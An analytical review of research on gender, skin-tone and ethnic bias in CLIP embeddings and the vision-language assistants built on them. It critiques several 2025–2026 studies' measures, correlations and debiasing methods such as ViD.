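Correcting an embedding helps people only if it also makes the products built on it fairer. The correction directly affects search and zero-shot classification, because both rely on the similarity scores it changes. Systems that caption images or answer questions about them, by contrast, usually keep only CLIP's image encoder. Developers train further layers to connect that encoder to a language model, which writes the text.

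Correcting CLIP's text embeddings can't help such a system, because it doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. Correcting the image embeddings may not help either, since the new layers can learn their own associations.

### Ten CLIP models and one language model

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether a more biased CLIP model produces a more biased assistant. They started with 29 CLIP models that differed in architecture, amount of training data and length of training. They then picked ten with similar general accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias for the resource-intensive part of the study. Matching the accuracy was sensible because Ghate and colleagues, in their comparison of 131 CLIP models, found that more biased encoders often performed better, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.8.

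Ramos and colleagues attached each of the ten CLIP models to the same language model, Phi-3. They trained only the connector, a two-layer network that translates image embeddings into input for Phi-3. The training used 558,000 captioned pictures and then questions and instructions about pictures, with the same data and settings for every CLIP model.

They used two measures of bias for CLIP and four for the finished assistants.

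| System | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | KL divergence of Recall@5 | How often each group's pictures retrieve the right caption |
| CLIP | MaxSkew | Each group's share of the top 1,000 FairFace pictures |
| Question answering | KL divergence of accuracy | How often the answers are right for each group |
| Question answering | Directional bias amplification | How far the answers exaggerate links between a group and an answer |
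| Captioning | KL divergence of CIDEr | How closely the captions match human ones for each group |
| Captioning | LIC | How much better a classifier can guess the group from the assistant's captions than from human ones |

The KL measures rescale the groups' scores to add up to one and compare the resulting shares with an equal split. If CLIP finds the right caption for 66% of pictures of men and 60% of pictures of women, the shares are 0.524 and 0.476 and the divergence is 0.0011. The divergence would be the same if the two groups' scores were swapped.

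Combining these measures with gender, skin tone and ethnicity gave 28 tests of Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The strongest correlation was 0.61, between ethnic bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the assistant (p = 0.06). Most of the correlations were weak, and none was significant at the 5% level.

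With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and a single test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 less than a third of the time. The 28 tests are more informative together, because if the true correlation were 0.5 in every case, seven or eight of them should have been significant. However, the tests share the same ten models, so they aren't independent.

Ramos and colleagues also checked the direction of the gaps, which KL does not measure. When a CLIP model did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people, the assistant built on it did not reliably do better on them too, and the same was true of gender.

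### Do the assistants all become alike?

Their explanation is that every connector has to produce output that the same fixed language model can use. With enough training, the ten sets of image representations converge, and so do the biases. On this account, the remaining differences between the assistants are random variation.

They tested this by comparing the models' lists of cosine similarities for all pairs of pictures in PHASE, a set of labelled web photographs. The average similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 before the training to 0.994 after it, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

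This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compared the lists by cosine similarity too. Suppose two lists both have the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, but their variations have nothing to do with each other. The cosine between them is then about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

which is 0.94 for an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.997 for 0.9 and 0.05. Connectors that merely squeezed all the pictures closer together could therefore produce the same rise. Subtracting each list's average first would have avoided the problem.

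The correlations might be weak for simpler reasons. Both CLIP measures compare images with texts, so they include the bias of a text encoder that the assistants don't use. The measures used before and after training also differ, and MaxSkew comes from cropped faces while the assistants' scores come from COCO photographs. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that such mismatches may have hidden real bias transfer in earlier work on language models.

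A correlation between models also can't detect a bias that all the models share. If all ten CLIP models associate nurses with women equally strongly, all ten assistants could inherit this bias, but there would be no difference between the CLIP models to correlate with. The results from Ramos and colleagues support the conclusion that choosing the CLIP model with the lowest bias score is not a reliable way to get a fairer assistant. This is narrower than their claim that the bias of the original CLIP model is "largely irrelevant" to the bias of the assistant.

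The amount of later training probably matters as well. Wang and Russakovsky, cited by Ramos and colleagues, found that image classifiers inherit bias from their original training only if the later training data are scarce or biased. A small classifier trained on a few hundred CLIP embeddings may therefore inherit CLIP's bias.

### Zero-shot search, where the correlation is 0.83

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in the embeddings and bias in zero-shot search, over 114 analyses of two CLIP models and BLIP-2.

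One of their experiments used 1,000 face pictures from a single group, such as Black women, made by blending real photographs to get enough faces. For each picture, they measured how much closer it was to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. They then retrieved the 500 closest texts from about 20,000, each containing one word, and averaged human ratings of how pleasant those words were. The correlation between the two scores shows whether pictures that are closer to the unpleasant words also retrieve less pleasant words.

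The correlation is unsurprising because both numbers come from the same cosine similarities. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't trivial, since its strength varies between groups. When BLIP-2 searched for images using texts that named a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men. They count 42 of the 114 analyses as baselines, such as tests of whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, but the other analyses give similar correlations.

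They also warn that larger models pass on more bias, because the larger CLIP model had higher correlations than the smaller one. But a higher correlation only means that the embedding score predicts the search results better, and those results may be no more biased.

The two papers can both be right because they compare different things. Ghate and colleagues compare pictures within one model, with no training between the two measurements, while Ramos and colleagues compare models after further training. If CLIP places one face closer to "rude" than another, a search for "rude" will rank that face higher. But we can't infer from this whether an assistant built on that CLIP model will call people rude more often than one built on a different CLIP model.

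So a corrected embedding should carry over to search more or less directly, but a captioning system needs a test of its own.

### Rankings that depend on the photographs

Even before any further training, which CLIP model is more biased depends on the pictures used to test it. Ramos and colleagues clustered the PHASE photographs by their embeddings and kept five groups of at least 100 pictures that were consistent across all 29 models. They ranked the models by bias in each group and compared these rankings with the ranking on the whole dataset.

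| Photographs | Correlation with overall gender bias | Correlation with overall skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs were significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars.

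Part of this is probably noise. If CLIP picks the right caption 60% of the time in a group of 50 men and 50 women, the difference in accuracy between men and women has a standard error of about ten points, so large gaps can arise by chance. Results on the watermarked photographs might also match the overall ranking simply because there are more of them.

Noise of this kind would also weaken the correlations with the assistants' bias. If only half of the variation in each measure reflected real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.4.

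### Objects and backgrounds that reveal gender

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tests for a more systematic fault. Men and women tend to appear with different objects and in different settings in the benchmark images, so a bias score may partly reflect how a model responds to those objects and settings.

They first trained classifiers to guess gender from incomplete information. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% of the time on FACET and 81% on PHASE, with COCO and a fourth dataset, MIAP, in between. Classifiers shown the picture with the person blacked out were right 58% to 66% of the time. Overall lighting was almost useless except on PHASE, where classifiers using it reached 60% accuracy.

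Then they altered the pictures slightly and measured the bias again. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed MaxSkew for CLIP ViT-B/32 by 12% to 22%, depending on the dataset, and weakly blurring the background changed it by 43% on PHASE. Changing the brightness shifted the CLIP models' scores by less than 3% on every dataset except PHASE. This makes it less likely that any alteration would have had the same effect, although changing the brightness removes less information than blacking out objects.

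For assistants, Hirota and colleagues measured the gap between men's and women's pictures in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as "Is this person selfish?". A weak blur changed this gap by up to 175%. They excluded only gaps below half a percentage point, so a change of 175% could amount to less than one point. But masking objects in FACET also changed the models' ranking, moving the assistant Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

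Whether this makes the original scores wrong depends on the question. The background shouldn't affect whether someone seems selfish. But a stethoscope is good evidence that someone is a doctor, so the results of a search for doctors should change when the stethoscope is removed.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a dataset without such clues, and recommend publishing a model's sensitivity to them alongside its bias score. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 that shifts by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 that shifts by 50%. This is debatable, because even a 50% increase would raise the second model's gap only to 0.045, the lowest value in the first model's range. They suggest a combined score, the gap times $(1+\alpha\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the relative shift. This score is lower for the first model only if $\alpha$ is above 2.

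### ViD: giving the picture more weight than the language model's habits

If assistants with different encoders show similar bias, some of it may come from the language model they share. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes this view. If most guards in a language model's training text are men, the model may call a guard "he" even when the picture shows a woman.

When an assistant writes, attention weights determine how much each word draws on the picture and how much on the other words. ViD changes these weights to favour the flow of information from picture to text, with separate strengths for the early, middle and late layers of the language model. It requires no training and adds less than 1% to the response time.

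Zhao and colleagues report a "bias score" that rises from 0.671 to 0.998 for the assistant LLaVA on COCO. Despite its name, the score measures how often the gender in the answer matches the annotators' label. They say it excludes answers that name no gender, but such answers apparently count as correct, because one rival method scored 1.0 on COCO without naming any gender. Combining the published scores with the share of answers that name a gender gives a clearer picture, in percent of all photographs.

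| Dataset | Right gender, before | Right gender, with ViD | Wrong gender, before | Wrong gender, with ViD | No gender, with ViD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 67.1 | 91.0 | 32.9 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| FACET | 92.7 | 94.7 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| FairFace | 96.6 | 93.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

ViD nearly eliminates gender errors on COCO and FACET, only partly because the models name gender less often. On FairFace, the number of correct answers falls, although there is little reason to omit gender when the pictures are close-ups of faces. The omissions were also uneven in a test on 5,000 FACET pictures, half of them of men. LLaVA with ViD named no gender in 209 cases, and the published counts imply that at least 149 of these were pictures of men.

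Getting a person's gender wrong is also not necessarily stereotyping. In the same FACET test, uncorrected LLaVA called 2,474 people men and 2,526 people women, so its mistakes went about equally in both directions. A separate FACET test that took occupation into account found a much smaller improvement. The bias score (lower is better here) fell from 0.114 to 0.097, a 14.7% drop.

The evidence that the language model causes the bias is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues let LLaVA's attention run only between words, only 244 of 5,000 answers named a gender. Of those, 63% were male, which suggests a male default. But they also argue that letting text influence the image representation brings the bias back. Allowing both directions led to 31 wrong genders, compared with 46 for the image-to-text direction alone.

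In a companion study, *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the sensitive layers directly. They asked a model whether a photograph showed, for example, a female guard. They then swapped the gender in the question and partly replaced one layer's activity with its activity for the original question. The language layers usually affected the answer most. This is expected because only the question changed, and LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question. The test therefore can't show how much bias enters through the image.

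Zhao and colleagues then weakened six of LLaVA's layers one at a time. A layer's sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.33) with how much weakening it improved the bias score, and weakening the second most sensitive layer had almost no effect. Weakening the image layers had a large effect, but they warn that this may just have damaged the model's vision and made it answer "no" more often.

### Correcting the image encoder of a finished assistant

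Some results do suggest that more of the bias comes from the image encoder. *Freeze and Reveal* fine-tuned one of CLIP's encoders at a time and measured the difference in how well CLIP recognized the gender of men and women in pictures of two people. Fine-tuning the text encoder reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.17, and fine-tuning the image encoder reduced it to 0.08, though PaliGemma2 showed the opposite pattern.

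An and colleagues switched off gender features in the image encoder of InternVL2, an already trained assistant. The share of questions on which its "yes" answers differed significantly between men and women fell by 40–50%. As in their search test, some of this improvement may come from the autoencoder rather than from switching off the features.

Other corrections have had mixed success. BendVLM made some of ClipCap's captions less harmful and others more harmful. Lin and colleagues reduced unfounded guesses about gender in LLaVA's captions by correcting its joint representation of image and prompt. In *ViD*'s comparison, SFID barely changed LLaVA's score on COCO, from 0.671 to 0.677. An adapted version of the text projection raised the score to 0.963, which is odd for a method meant to remove gender information. The score may partly reflect how the answers mention people, since any answer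 with a female word counts as female even if it also mentions a man.

The timing of a correction could explain why An and colleagues saw an effect but Ramos and colleagues found no reliable link. Ramos and colleagues trained each connector with its own CLIP model, so it could compensate for differences between the models. A connector that has finished training can't adapt to a later change in the encoder. Developers who correct the encoder before training an assistant on it may therefore lose much of the benefit, just as retraining a classifier undid most of the benefit of LEACE.
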